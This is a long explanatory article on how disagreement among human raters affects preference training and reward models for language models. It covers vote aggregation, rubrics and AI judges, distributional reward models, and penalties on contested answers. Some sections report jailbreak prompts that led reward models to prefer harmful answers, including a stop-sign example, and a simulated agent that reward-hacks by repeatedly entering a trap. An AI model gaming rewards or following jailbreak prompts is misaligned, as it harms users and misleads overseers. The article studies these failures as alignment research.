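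UltraFeedback, another common dataset, has no human votes. It contains about 64,000 prompts, each with four answers. According to *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), GPT-4 scored the answers, and a popular simplified version of the dataset labels the highest-scoring answer "chosen" and a random one of the other three "rejected".

In 2026, *Helpful or Safe?* compared 500 of those labels with the verdicts of other scorers. Two general-purpose reward models agreed with 73.0% and 74.6% of the labels. A scorer trained on safety data agreed with only 45.2%, slightly below the 50% expected by chance. This safety scorer was one component of the second general-purpose model, so that model's agreement with the labels depended on which qualities it scored.

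That result is good evidence that the labels carry little information about safety, but only weak evidence that more than half of them favour dangerous answers. UltraFeedback's original scores cover helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and following instructions, with no separate score for harmlessness. Many of its prompts probably raise no safety issue, and on those a safety scorer's preference may be close to arbitrary.

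### Whether the loss makes models less safe

None of these results shows that a model trained on merged votes behaves worse. Ali and colleagues tested this more directly by training models on the same ratings merged in different ways. Their participants had rated answers to prompts about gender on a five-point scale, averaging 3.1 raters per answer. The team trained seven small models whose safety restrictions had been removed. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. GPT-4o-mini then scored the toxicity of each model's answers from 0 to 1.

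| How the team handled disagreement | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Kept every rating | −0.242 |
| Averaged the ratings | −0.229 |
| Took the most common rating | −0.158 |
| Kept one rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Kept only items with full agreement | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement among raters that looks like noise may be an essential safety signal.

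The experiment does not separate the effect of disagreement from the effect of dataset size. Keeping every rating gave the models up to 5,475 toxicity ratings to learn from, while using one label per answer gave them at most 1,761. Raters differed by at least one point on about 85% of answers, so the full-agreement dataset may have had only about 260 examples, which could be enough to explain its poor result.

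Averaging also leaves one label per answer, yet it worked almost as well as keeping every rating, so the amount of data cannot explain the whole gap with majority voting. An average still hides disagreement, since three ratings of 3 have the same average as ratings of 1, 3 and 5. But it gives some influence to the raters in the minority and to the strength of their ratings. With about three raters and five options, there is often no majority. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, the extended version of the study, explains that the team broke ties at random, which may be why majority voting did little better than using one rater.

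The choice of raters mattered less than how their ratings were combined. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than models trained on men's, while models trained on every rating and models trained on majority votes differed by 0.084. Emotional awareness scores were 0.049 higher for models trained on liberal participants' ratings than for those trained on conservative participants', and 0.046 higher for models trained on White participants' ratings than for those trained on Black participants'. Neither pair differed significantly in toxicity.

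The study supports keeping minority ratings when a dataset has few raters per item. However, it measured average toxicity across a set of prompts and did not check whether the models handled contested requests better. A model can become less toxic overall and still answer confidently where people are deeply divided.

### The case for a single label

One good reason for a developer to merge votes is to correct individual raters' mistakes. If five raters each recognise the better answer 80% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 94% of the time.

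A deployed model also needs a consistent policy. Suppose 60% of raters would answer a dangerous-sounding request and 40% would refuse. A model that copied this split would answer 60% of the time. A user who asked three times would then have a 94% chance of getting the answer at least once, so the people who wanted a refusal would have gained almost nothing. Zhang and colleagues accept that developers may prefer one rule, such as refusing whenever any user would want a refusal, or asking a question when a prompt is ambiguous.

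This argument justifies making a single decision but not discarding the votes. A developer can keep the 60/40 record and use it to choose between answering, refusing and asking. The argument also doesn't show that the majority should set the policy. Votes on individual answers may be a poor way to make rules, especially if most voters bear none of the risk, as with the Pell Grant information.

Written rules are an alternative, because the people who write them can consider rare but serious harms, explain their reasons and revise a rule that works badly. Detailed rules also make raters agree more, though their judgements aren't necessarily better.

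*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on 30 legal tasks. An AI model answered each task at three intended levels of quality. Practising lawyers either scored the answers against a rubric (a written list of criteria) or chose the better of two. The rankings from the paired choices had an average correlation of 0.908 with the intended order, compared with 0.150 for the rubric scores. Choosing also took less than half as long as scoring.

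The difference is smaller for individual judgements, where paired choices matched the intended order 67% of the time and rubrics 54%. Each task had only three answers to rank, so combining many judgements can turn a modest advantage into a nearly perfect order. The study also concerned the quality of legal work, where experienced lawyers may recognise strengths that no rubric includes. A rule about what a model must never help with serves a different purpose. Still, the results are evidence against any general claim that written criteria decide cases better than votes.

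Accuracy also depends heavily on who writes the rubric. In *RubricBench* (2026), two people judged 100 pairs of answers. They picked the correct answer 92% of the time with rubrics written by people, but only 61% with rubrics written by an AI model. The same change lowered an AI judge's accuracy from 83% to 54%, close to chance.

### Rubrics, constitutions and AI feedback in current practice

Developers have moved part of their training from votes to written principles and AI judges, but they still use votes widely. Yang and colleagues describe preferences and rubrics as the two dominant kinds of feedback for tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically.

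*Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) sets out the objectives that Anthropic's models should meet across tasks. Anthropic says in a post on its alignment research that it aligns Claude with three kinds of training: documents that reflect the constitution, demonstrations of good responses to difficult questions, and reinforcement learning in varied settings. None of these requires a majority vote on pairs of answers, though human preferences could supply some of the rewards in the reinforcement learning.

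That account does not specify the remaining share of human votes, how many people judge the same answer, or what happens when they disagree. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how often split votes affect Claude's training. Public datasets such as MultiPref and HelpSteer2 show how raters disagree, but the private data behind commercial models may differ.

Written principles can also shift disagreement to stages where no votes are recorded. The people who draft a constitution may argue over a sentence, but the model receives only the final wording. A judge applying the principles to an answer may then have to decide which of two criteria matters more. If one AI model makes all these decisions, there is no record of how another judge would have decided.

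In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of judge matters. They trained the same small model on medical questions five times, with the same rubrics but a different AI judge each time. On HealthBench, a test of health answers, the trained models scored between 0.296 and 0.339, compared with 0.257 before training. The choice of judge changed the score by up to 0.043, about half the largest gain from training.

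Each model also learned its own judge's preferences. On a sample of the test, 97% of answers from the model trained under one judge reached the length limit, compared with 16% under another. Length was also the most common cause of split votes among the people in MultiPref. A shared rubric had not removed that kind of disagreement.

Liu and colleagues then trained with two judges at once and used their disagreement as a filter. The method has four steps:

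1. The model writes eight answers to a question.
2. Both judges score each answer against the rubric.
3. If their scores for an answer differ by more than a set amount, the system replaces that answer's score with the average of the undisputed answers.
4. Training makes answers with above-average scores more likely and those with below-average scores less likely. A disputed answer now sits exactly at the average, so it has no direct effect.

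With one pair of judges, the filter excluded about 5% of answers and raised the HealthBench score from 0.307 to 0.347. With another pair, whose scores the team also weighted by each judge's confidence, it raised the score from 0.330 to 0.364. Simply averaging two judges' scores did not beat the best single judge. On science questions, the best filter excluded about 24% of answers, but the gain over the best single judge was not statistically significant.

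The medical results may also partly reflect random variation between training runs. In a test of different thresholds on a smaller set of questions, excluding 5% of answers raised the score from 0.314 to 0.330, while excluding only 2% lowered it to 0.273. It is hard to see why a milder filter would lower the score so much. The team repeated its science training five times but does not report repeats for medicine.

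Any gain is in average quality. The filter resembles the one behind the original HelpSteer2 release, except that it discards answers during training when two AI judges disagree about them. Liu and colleagues warn that it could exclude cases where one judge correctly flags a safety problem that the other misses. The model would then learn nothing from the dangerous answer, when it should have learned to avoid it. Because the system identifies these disputes before discarding them, a developer could apply the same filter and also send the excluded answers to a person.

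## Reward models that predict how far raters would split

A developer can have four people rate each answer in a dataset, but not every answer a model writes in training or in use. A reward model could estimate the reward spread for those answers, which is how widely raters would differ about each one. A single score can't represent this spread, so some researchers have built reward models that output a distribution of scores.

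### Disagreement among people and a model's own ignorance

A reward model can predict a wide range of scores for an answer because raters would disagree about it, or because the model was trained on too few similar examples to predict the right score precisely. More data reduces the uncertainty caused by having too few examples, but not the disagreement among raters.

*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) gives an example of ignorance. Ten reward models, trained separately on the same data with the same settings, gave different scores to one answer about Superman's first appearance. All ten had learned from the same votes, so the differences between their scores do not represent differences between raters. Researchers call such a group of models an ensemble and commonly use the variance of its scores to measure ignorance.

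*RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of ways to measure ignorance, sets out a standard formula that separates the two:

total variance of a vote = variance between the models' predictions + average variance that the models expect in the vote

Suppose two models predict how a rater will vote on a pair, with 1 for answer A and 0 for answer B. If both predict a 50% chance of A, their predictions have no variance, and each prediction implies a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 in the vote. If one model predicts a 100% chance of A and the other predicts 0%, the variance between predictions is 0.25 and the expected variance in the vote is 0. The total variance is 0.25 in both cases, but in the first, raters are split, while in the second, the developer needs more labels or a better model. The expected variance in the vote also includes raters who would change their own answer on another day, so it doesn't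 measure only disagreement between raters.

Research on reward models often blurs the distinction between a model's ignorance and disagreement among raters. In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) illustrate a method for cautious scoring with ten reward models, eight of which score an answer highly while two flag it. Ten human raters could split the same way. The method is meant to account for the models' ignorance, and they warn that the variance helps only if it tracks that ignorance, but their formula works with any distribution of rewards, including one that describes raters. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) measures the spread across an ensemble and the spread across several human scores separately.

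A reward model can also account for differences between raters without treating them as disagreement. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, Liu, Lu and Sun (2025) assume that every answer has one true reward and that raters differ in how reliably they follow it. They calculate a confidence interval for each reward, which narrows as votes accumulate. But they interpret a consistent preference for low-reward answers as a lack of expertise or even hostile behaviour, so a minority with different values would count as unreliable.

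### The mean-and-variance model

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed two kinds of reward model that predict the spread among raters. One, the mean-and-variance model, takes a prompt and an answer, like any reward model, but returns a mean, μ, and a standard deviation, σ, which describe a bell curve of the scores different raters would give. The team stresses that σ would remain even with unlimited votes, because it does not represent uncertainty from limited data.

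The difference between two independent bell-curve scores also follows a bell curve, which gives the probability of a vote:

probability that a rater prefers A = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. Suppose A has a mean of 1 and B has a mean of 0. If both standard deviations are 0.5, the formula gives Φ(1.41), so 92% of raters prefer A. If both are 2, it gives Φ(0.35), or 64%. A Bradley-Terry model could represent the closer vote only by moving the two scores closer together.

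Raters never state an answer's standard deviation, σ, so the model has to infer it from how often the answer beats different opponents. Suppose one opponent's mean is 1 point below the answer's and another's is 1 point above, and both have a σ of 0.5. If the answer's σ is also 0.5, it beats the weaker opponent 92% of the time and the stronger one 8% of the time. If its σ is 3, those rates become 63% and 37%, because some raters love the answer and others hate it whatever the alternative. Datasets such as MultiPref have only two answers per prompt, so the model has to infer this pattern from similar texts.

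Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the model on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. The text explained 89% of the variation in scores for a model trained only on the helpfulness pairs, 77% for one trained only on the harmlessness pairs, and 53% for one trained on both. The combined model's scores reflected the conflict between the helpfulness and harmlessness instructions, although it was not given those instructions. The spread of scores can therefore reveal a hidden conflict, though here the conflict was between instructions, not groups of people.

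Zhang and colleagues changed the training to use more of what raters had said:

- They kept ties and the strength of each preference. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant one.
- They allowed the two scores to be correlated, since a rater who likes one of two similar answers will probably like the other. The more raters called a tie, the higher the correlation. It reduces the variance of the difference during training, and the finished model does not use it.
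- They trained the model to match the proportions of all the raters' labels on a pair.

The table shows what such a model would predict for a pair where A's mean is 1 point higher.

| Vote | Difference has a standard deviation of 1 | Difference has a standard deviation of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| A significantly better | 31% | 43% |
| A slightly better | 38% | 13% |
| Tie | 24% | 13% |
| B slightly better | 6% | 11% |
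| B significantly better | 1% | 20% |

If raters significantly prefer opposite answers, the second column fits their votes much better, so training pushes the standard deviations up.

### The categorical model

A categorical model assigns a probability to each of several score levels, without assuming a bell curve. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained theirs on pairwise choices. Zhang and colleagues used the 1-to-5 scores that HelpSteer2's raters gave each answer, and trained the model to predict the share of raters who gave each score. If four raters gave an answer 1, 4, 4 and 5, the model learns to predict 25% for a score of 1, 50% for 4 and 25% for 5.

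The average of the predicted scores shows which answer people would prefer. To measure how divisive an answer is, the team multiplied the predicted share of 1s by the predicted share of 5s. If the model predicts that 10% of raters will give a 1 and 10% will give a 5, the result is 0.01. If it predicts 40% at each end, the result is 0.16. The maximum is 0.25. The measure misses milder splits. If the model predicts that half the raters will give a 2 and half will give a 4, the result is 0.

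### How well these models detect split votes

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the models could find pairs on which raters had significant preferences in opposite directions. They used 500 new pairs from each dataset and measured performance by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the model gives a higher disagreement score to a random pair with such a split than to a random one without. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.

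For single-score models, the team treated a small gap between the two answers' scores as a sign of disagreement. For mean-and-variance models, the disagreement score rises with the two standard deviations and falls with the gap between the means.

| Reward model | AUROC, MultiPref | AUROC, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Single score, six models | 0.40–0.49 | 0.48–0.49 |
| Mean and variance, Siththaranjan and colleagues' training | 0.55 | 0.57 |
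| Mean and variance, Zhang and colleagues' training | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Categorical | – | 0.65 |

Zhang and colleagues' mean-and-variance model matched the Bradley-Terry models at predicting which answer raters preferred, so estimating the spread did not reduce its accuracy. With the older training, accuracy on MultiPref fell from about 66% to 53%.

Even 0.65 is a weak result. In HelpSteer2, raters had strong opposing preferences on 150 of every 1,000 pairs. If disagreement scores follow bell curves of equal width for these split pairs and for the rest, a developer who wrongly flags 20% of the rest will catch only 38% of the splits. Per 1,000 pairs, the developer would catch 57 splits, miss 93 and raise 170 false alarms. A quarter of the flagged pairs would be real splits, compared with 15% in a random sample. To catch 80% of the splits, the developer would have to flag about 640 of the 1,000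 pairs.

A detector of this strength can help choose a sample for people to inspect, but it should not be used to decide whether a particular answer needs review. Zhang and colleagues used one to choose the WildBench prompts they checked by hand. For each prompt, they averaged the divisiveness of answers from five leading models, which reduces the effect of errors on single answers.

Some of the weakness comes from the test itself. With three to five raters per pair, chance affects which pairs count as split, so even a perfect model of public opinion would score below 1. The test set is also small. If about 75 of the 500 HelpSteer2 pairs were split, sampling error alone could move the 0.65 score by about 0.07 in either direction. The categorical model's advantage over single scores is probably real, but its lead over the mean-and-variance model is less certain.

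The larger problem for safety is that a detector trained on HelpSteer2's votes may mainly recognise answers that some people find too long. The dataset's raters often split over length or format, and none of the sampled splits involved a safety refusal.

Research on offensive language gives similar results for simpler text models. Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, trained models on offensive, hateful and toxic comments that several people had rated. The predicted variance of the ratings correlated with the actual variance at about 0.3 to 0.45. Predicting the whole distribution of ratings worked no better than predicting the variance directly.

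They also looked for comments that people had rated at opposite ends of the scale. In one, the writer condemned men who call their girlfriends insulting names. Three raters found the comment inoffensive and two found it offensive, apparently because it repeated the insults. The models tended to underestimate opposition on the most polarised comments, which matter most for a safety signal.

### Why pairwise votes cannot fix the size of the spread

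Training a mean-and-variance model only on which answer won cannot determine the scale of its means and standard deviations, however many votes are collected. In the earlier example, means of 1 and 0 with standard deviations of 0.5 gave A 92% of the votes. Doubling all four numbers, to means of 2 and 0 and standard deviations of 1, doubles both the gap and the combined spread, so their ratio is still 1.41 and the prediction is still 92%. Doubling every mean and standard deviation in the dataset therefore leaves every prediction unchanged, as does adding the same amount to every mean.

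Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) describe this problem formally in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*. Statisticians call it non-identifiability, meaning that different parameter values fit all possible data equally well. Unlike ordinary uncertainty, it would remain however many votes were collected.

A rule such as "send an answer to a person if its standard deviation exceeds 2" therefore has no fixed meaning. A second training run on the same votes could produce values half as large, and the rule would then send far fewer answers. A developer can still rank answers by spread within one trained model, or use ratios. The share of variation that Siththaranjan and colleagues calculated is a ratio, so doubling every number leaves it unchanged.

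Zhang and colleagues' version avoids much of the problem because its cut-offs are fixed. If every mean and standard deviation doubled, fewer differences would fall between −0.5 and 0.5, and the model would predict too few ties. Fixed cut-offs work only if raters mean roughly the same thing by a slight preference. The categorical model already has a fixed scale because it is trained on scores from 1 to 5.

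### Two anchors

Fang and colleagues fix the scale with information about single answers. They choose two quality thresholds, called anchors, and ask how likely an answer's score is to exceed each one. Each probability corresponds to a number of standard deviations, *z*, found by running the normal distribution function backwards. Two equations then determine the two unknowns:

standard deviation = (upper threshold − lower threshold) / (*z* for the lower threshold − *z* for the upper threshold)

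mean = lower threshold + standard deviation × *z* for the lower threshold

Suppose the lower threshold is −1, for an acceptable answer, and the upper one is 1, for a good answer. If 84% of raters find an answer at least acceptable and 50% find it good, the *z* values are 1 and 0. The standard deviation is (1 − (−1)) / (1 − 0) = 2, and the mean is −1 + 2 × 1 = 1. If 98% found the answer at least acceptable and 50% found it good, the *z* values would be about 2 and 0. The mean would still be 1, but the standard deviation would be about 1.

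Doubling the numbers can now be detected. With a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 4, the model would predict that 60% of raters find the first answer good, but the observed share is 50%.

The team added these anchors to a mean-and-variance model and trained it on four datasets with split votes, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2. After training on MultiPref, versions with anchors picked the better answer on 78% to 82% of pairs in RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. The same model without anchors scored 73%, and Bradley-Terry models scored 72% with soft labels and 76% with majority labels. But on a second test, one version with anchors scored 58.2%, slightly below the 59.3% of the Bradley-Terry model with soft labels.

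Fang and colleagues derived the anchor labels from model scores, not from human ratings. The scores came from Skywork, an existing reward model, or from DeepSeek models acting as judges. They placed two thresholds at set points in the distribution of those scores and labelled each answer as below both, between them or above both. None of the comparison models received this extra information, so some of the improvement may come from copying a stronger model's judgement rather than from fixing the scale.

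The source of the labels also changes what the predicted standard deviation means. The proof assumes that anchor labels and human votes reflect the same underlying scores, but a label based on one Skywork score doesn't capture any disagreement among people. If the model cannot predict which side of a threshold Skywork's score will fall on, training can raise the standard deviation, which then reflects uncertainty about Skywork's score rather than disagreement among people. The main tests measured accuracy and the quality of predicted probabilities, so they cannot show whether the standard deviations match real splits among people.

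Thresholds drawn from human ratings would be a better basis for a safety signal. HelpSteer2 already has several people's scores for each answer, so a developer could use two points on its rating scale as thresholds. For other data, raters could label each answer bad, acceptable or good, as well as choosing the one they prefer.

### Subgroups that pooled votes conceal

Even a correctly scaled spread does not show who disagrees with whom. *Aggregate Preference Optimization Hides a Posterior Identifiability Failure for Pluralistic Alignment*, a 2026 position paper, argues that a developer cannot work out both the make-up of the subgroups and what each one prefers from pooled pairwise votes, however many there are. As with the sleeping pills and the film, opposed camps can produce the same split in the vote as general indifference.

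The paper demonstrates this with two simulated groups that hold opposing preferences over five qualities of an answer. A single Bradley-Terry model trained on their pooled votes gave almost no weight to any of the qualities. It predicted the pooled vote well, with a mean squared error of 0.008, but predicted each group's preferences poorly, with an error of 0.06 to 0.07, about eight times as large.

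These groups are invented and deliberately in sharp conflict, so the size of the gap is little evidence about real raters. The underlying point holds more widely, but only for votes that can't be linked to the people who cast them. If a developer keeps an anonymous identifier for each rater, patterns across many items can show that the same people tend to vote together. The position paper recommends that researchers report the composition of subgroups and the results within each one, measure the gap between group and overall results, and test how far their conclusions depend on the assumed mix of groups.

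Reviewers need to know which raters disagree as well as how many. If 30% of raters object to an answer about disability, it matters whether they are a random 30% or nearly all the disabled raters.

The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes an alternative to a single distribution, which is to train a small set of reward models whose combined choices match the observed vote shares. Each model has a coherent set of preferences, and the mixture preserves the disagreement. The ten models that scored the Superman answer were also an ensemble, but they differed only because of chance in training, whereas these models represent different points of view. The models need not correspond to real groups, since several mixtures may fit the same pooled votes.

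### Answers with several peaks

A bell curve has one peak, so it describes two opposed camps poorly. If half of the raters give an answer 0 out of 4 and the other half give it 4, the curve peaks at the mean of 2, a score that nobody gave. Its large standard deviation shows that the raters differ but not that they form two camps.

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, built a reward model that can represent several peaks. It uses diffusion, a technique behind many image generators:

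1. A language model turns the prompt and answer into a list of numbers that summarises them.
2. During training, the system adds random noise to the answer's known scores, and a small network learns to work out what noise was added.
3. To score a new answer, the network starts from pure noise and removes it in ten steps, which leaves one plausible score.
4. The system repeats this 32 times with different noise. The 32 scores form the predicted distribution, which can have any shape.

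The team first checked whether human ratings of an answer cluster around more than one value. In HelpSteer2, 28% of answers had helpfulness ratings in separate clusters, and 24% had both low and high ratings. With so few raters per answer, some of those clusters must be due to chance. In MultiPref, raters preferred opposite answers overall on 46% of pairs. Their judgements of harmlessness were fully consistent on 87% of pairs, though many of those pairs probably contained nothing harmful.

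The diffusion model's predicted distributions came closer to the human ratings than simple alternatives did. For helpfulness, the predicted ratings would have to move by an average of 0.80 points on the five-level scale to match the real ones, compared with 1.03 points when the same overall distribution was used for every answer. For correctness, the model also did better on this measure but slightly worse on two others. The comparison did not include a mean-and-variance or categorical model fitted to each answer, so it does not show that representing several peaks improves on those approaches.

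The model also predicted distributions with several peaks more often when raters were more divided: for 37.6% of answers whose helpfulness ratings differed by at most one point, and for 63.2% of polarised answers, which received both low and high ratings. Among 1,000 answers like those in HelpSteer2, flagging predictions with several peaks would catch about 154 of the 243 polarised answers, but would also flag about 212 of the 565 on which raters nearly agreed. This corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.63 for telling the two groups apart. The more flexible distribution is not yet clearly better than the categorical model at detecting disagreement.

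The peaks may also partly reflect missing information. The team trained the model on 569,000 examples scored for qualities such as helpfulness and coherence. The model predicts several scores for a new answer if similar-looking answers received different scores. Those scores may differ because raters disagreed, or because the answers differed in ways that the language model's summary missed.

The team's tests of abstention suggest that, in at least some cases, the predicted uncertainty reflects the model's ignorance. The system skipped the 30% of items on which the predicted distributions made the choice between answers least certain. Its accuracy on the rest rose from 74.0% to 78.5% for pairs judged on harmlessness, from 80.8% to 88.1% for pairs judged on helpfulness, and from 50.8% to 57.0% for choosing among answers to maths problems. The maths problems have correct answers, so the uncertainty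 there came from the model's inability to recognise them and not from a conflict of values. To find out how often a predicted distribution with several peaks reflects a real split among raters, a developer would have to collect new ratings from many people on a sample of the flagged answers.

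## Penalising contested answers in training and generation

A developer who can estimate how much raters would disagree about an answer can lower that answer's score when the estimate is high. This rule is called risk-averse because it gives up some average reward to avoid bad outcomes. The developer can apply it during training, so that the language model learns to write less divisive answers, or during generation, by having the model write several answers and showing the user the one with the highest score after the penalty.

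### How a penalty changes the winner

The simplest rule scores each answer by its mean rating minus a multiple of the standard deviation. Another rule uses a low quantile, such as the 5th percentile, which is the score at the edge of the least satisfied 5% of raters. The two rules are equivalent when the ratings follow a bell curve, because each percentile is then a fixed number of standard deviations from the mean. For example, the 1st percentile is always 2.33 standard deviations below it.

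Suppose a user asks how to fast for a week. One answer gives a detailed plan. It gets a 10 from 60% of raters and a 0 from the other 40%, who think it is dangerous. Another answer gives general cautions and suggests seeing a doctor. It gets a 3 from 90% of raters and a 1 from the rest. The request is invented, but the scores come from a proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues.

| Answer | Mean | Standard deviation | Mean minus one standard deviation | 5th percentile |
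|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed plan | 6.0 | 4.9 | 1.1 | 0 |
| General cautions | 2.8 | 0.6 | 2.2 | 1 |

The plan wins on the mean but loses under both cautious rules. Under the subtraction rule, it loses once the multiple exceeds about 0.74, so the result depends on which multiple the developer chooses.

Pairwise votes cannot determine the scale of a mean-and-variance model, but this problem does not affect this use of the spread. Doubling every mean and standard deviation doubles every penalised score, so the ranking stays the same.

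### The jailbreak experiment

In 2023, Siththaranjan and colleagues tested risk aversion on jailbreak prompts that other researchers had written. They drew 187 pairs from the replies of ChatGPT and Claude, each with one safe and one harmful answer to the same prompt. A reward model failed on a pair if it scored the harmful answer higher, because RLHF with that model would then encourage such answers.

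One prompt asked for a Wikipedia article about the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. The standard reward model scored the article higher than a refusal. The mean-and-variance model also gave the article a higher mean, but it predicted a wider spread for the article, so the refusal scored higher at the 1st percentile, the quantile the team used throughout.

| Reward model | Training labels | Preferred the harmful answer | Picked the more helpful answer to ordinary prompts |
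|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance, scored by the mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, scored by the 1st percentile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, scored by the mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, scored by the 1st percentile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

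Risk aversion cut the failure rate by a third in one model and by more than half in the other, and accuracy on ordinary prompts fell by two points or not at all. The improvement over the standard model is smaller, because both distributional models did worse than the standard model before the penalty. With the penalty, the mean-and-variance model failed on 9 fewer pairs than the standard model, which could be chance, and the categorical model failed on 22 fewer, which is less likely to be.

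The disagreement in this experiment was between two labelling goals, helpfulness and harmlessness. The researchers did not test whether people applying the same standard would disagree about the same pair. In the original data, most prompts in the helpfulness half were ordinary requests, while most in the harmlessness half were attempts to provoke the chatbot, so a reward model could infer from the prompt which goal applied. To prevent this and increase the conflict, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data according to the opposite goal. The new labels also added noise, since GPT-3.5 agreed with the original raters only 63% of the time when labelling by the same goal.

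The penalty worked here because safety was one side of the hidden conflict. If raters had been divided over length or tone, using the same low quantile would have penalised long or stiff answers instead.

The experiment also tested only how the reward model chose between two finished answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues did not train a chatbot on the penalised scores. That would be a harder test, because the chatbot would write many new answers, and training would favour any harmful ones whose spread the reward model underestimated.

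### Choosing among finished answers

Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DARC*, apply the penalty after training, which leaves the language model unchanged. Their method can take its estimate of disagreement from several people's ratings or from several reward models, but by default it uses rewording:

1. The language model writes a set of answers to the prompt, 16 in the automated tests.
2. A language model rewords each answer several times without changing its facts or meaning.
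3. A reward model scores every version. The standard deviation of the scores stands in for disagreement among people.
4. The system gives each answer a cautious value, −ln(average of e^(−score)), in which the lowest scores count most.
5. In the version that did best, the system takes all the answers whose value is within 0.25 of the highest and picks the one with the smallest spread.

With the scores from the fasting example, this formula would give the detailed plan a value of 0.9 and the general cautions 2.5.

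Five people then rated the chosen answers from 0 to 10, without knowing which method had picked them. The baseline was the usual practice of picking the answer with the highest reward-model score.

| Measure | Highest reward-model score | DARC |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 7.56 | 8.08 |
| Standard deviation among raters | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Average rating on the worst tenth of prompts | 6.73 | 7.62 |

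The average rating improved by 0.13 points on the fifth of prompts where raters had agreed most about the usual choice, and by 1.04 points on the fifth where they had agreed least. Some of that pattern may be an artefact, because one unusually harsh rating both widens the spread of ratings for the usual choice and lowers their average, which makes it easier for any alternative to look better. The size of the overall gain is also uncertain, because an appendix gives an average improvement of only 0.13 points in what appears to be the same comparison.

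A penalty could raise the average human rating only if the usual choice was not already the highest-rated answer, so the higher ratings suggest that the reward model had been picking the wrong answers. This is likely when a system takes the highest of many imperfect scores, because the top answer is often one that the reward model overrates. An answer whose score falls when rephrased is a good candidate for such an error. Five other selection methods in the comparison, several designed to limit reward-model mistakes, also raised the average rating, to between 7.71 and 7.83. DARC may therefore owe much of its success to correcting the reward model, and less to accounting for human disagreement.

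Rewording spread tracks human disagreement to some extent. The two had a rank correlation of 0.65, which fell to 0.41 after Zou and colleagues accounted for answer length and average score. Of the 100 prompts with the most human disagreement, 64 were also among the 100 with the highest rewording spread.

Rater disagreement does not always match how much the reward model's score changes when an answer is reworded. For a riddle about overtaking the second runner in a race, almost all the raters gave the answer the same score, but the reward model's score varied widely with the formatting. Another prompt asked for "z − x" in terms of y without giving enough information. Raters disagreed about the reply, while the reward model's score barely moved. A developer who relied on rewording would miss the second case, even though asking the user for the missing information would be an obvious response.

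Rewording also cannot reveal a conflict of values that the reward model has not learned. If the model gives a dangerous answer a high score in every phrasing, the spread is small and the penalty has little effect.

### Discounting rewards in simulated tasks

The method in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* builds the penalty into training. It divides the estimated value of an action by a number that grows with two kinds of spread:

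penalised value = average value / (1 + model spread + annotator spread)

This formula uses the paper's standard settings. The model spread comes from five estimates of the action's value, so it reflects the system's uncertainty about that value. The annotator spread comes from three simulated annotators, not from people. An action with an average value of 6 and a spread of 1 from each source scores 6 / 3 = 2, so it ranks below an action with an average value of 3 and no spread from either source.

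The main test was a small grid in which a simulated agent had to reach a goal worth 10 points. A trap on the way gave a reward of 4 on each visit, although the true objective penalised going there. By the end of training, an ordinary agent entered the trap about 16 times per episode, while an agent penalised for both annotator spread and model spread almost never did. Penalising only annotator spread reduced the number of visits to 9, and penalising only model spread reduced it to 4. Measuring both without penalising either reduced it to 13.5.

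The simulation assumes a link between disagreement and danger that would have to be demonstrated in a real system. One of the three annotators was scripted to give erratic scores at the trap and steadier ones elsewhere. The paper also assumes that errors in the reward are bounded by a function that rises with the spread of scores. The experiment confirms that the penalty works under these conditions, as expected, but it cannot show that real raters disagree where a reward is wrong.

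The results also leave unclear whether the cautious agent still reached the goal. Its average return was 9.1 by the observed reward and −4.0 by the true reward. Since it avoided the trap, the two should have been nearly equal. A return of 9.1 fits an agent that reaches the goal in about ten steps, with a penalty of 0.1 per step. A return of −4.0 is exactly what an agent would get by wandering for the full 40 steps without reaching the goal. The paper reports a gap of 3.2 between the two returns, but its own figures give 13.1.

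### Protecting the worst-off group

A penalty on the spread of ratings does not depend on which raters are dissatisfied. Other methods try to identify groups with different preferences and protect each of them. A max-min rule scores each answer by how well it satisfies the least satisfied group, then chooses the answer with the highest score. MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues proposed in 2024, estimates a mixture of preferences from the data and trains the language model by this rule.

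Pareto methods look for answers that can't be improved for one group without becoming worse for another. This standard rules out few answers. In the fasting example it rules out neither answer, since 60% of raters are better off with the plan and the others with the cautions. A developer still needs a rule for choosing between them.

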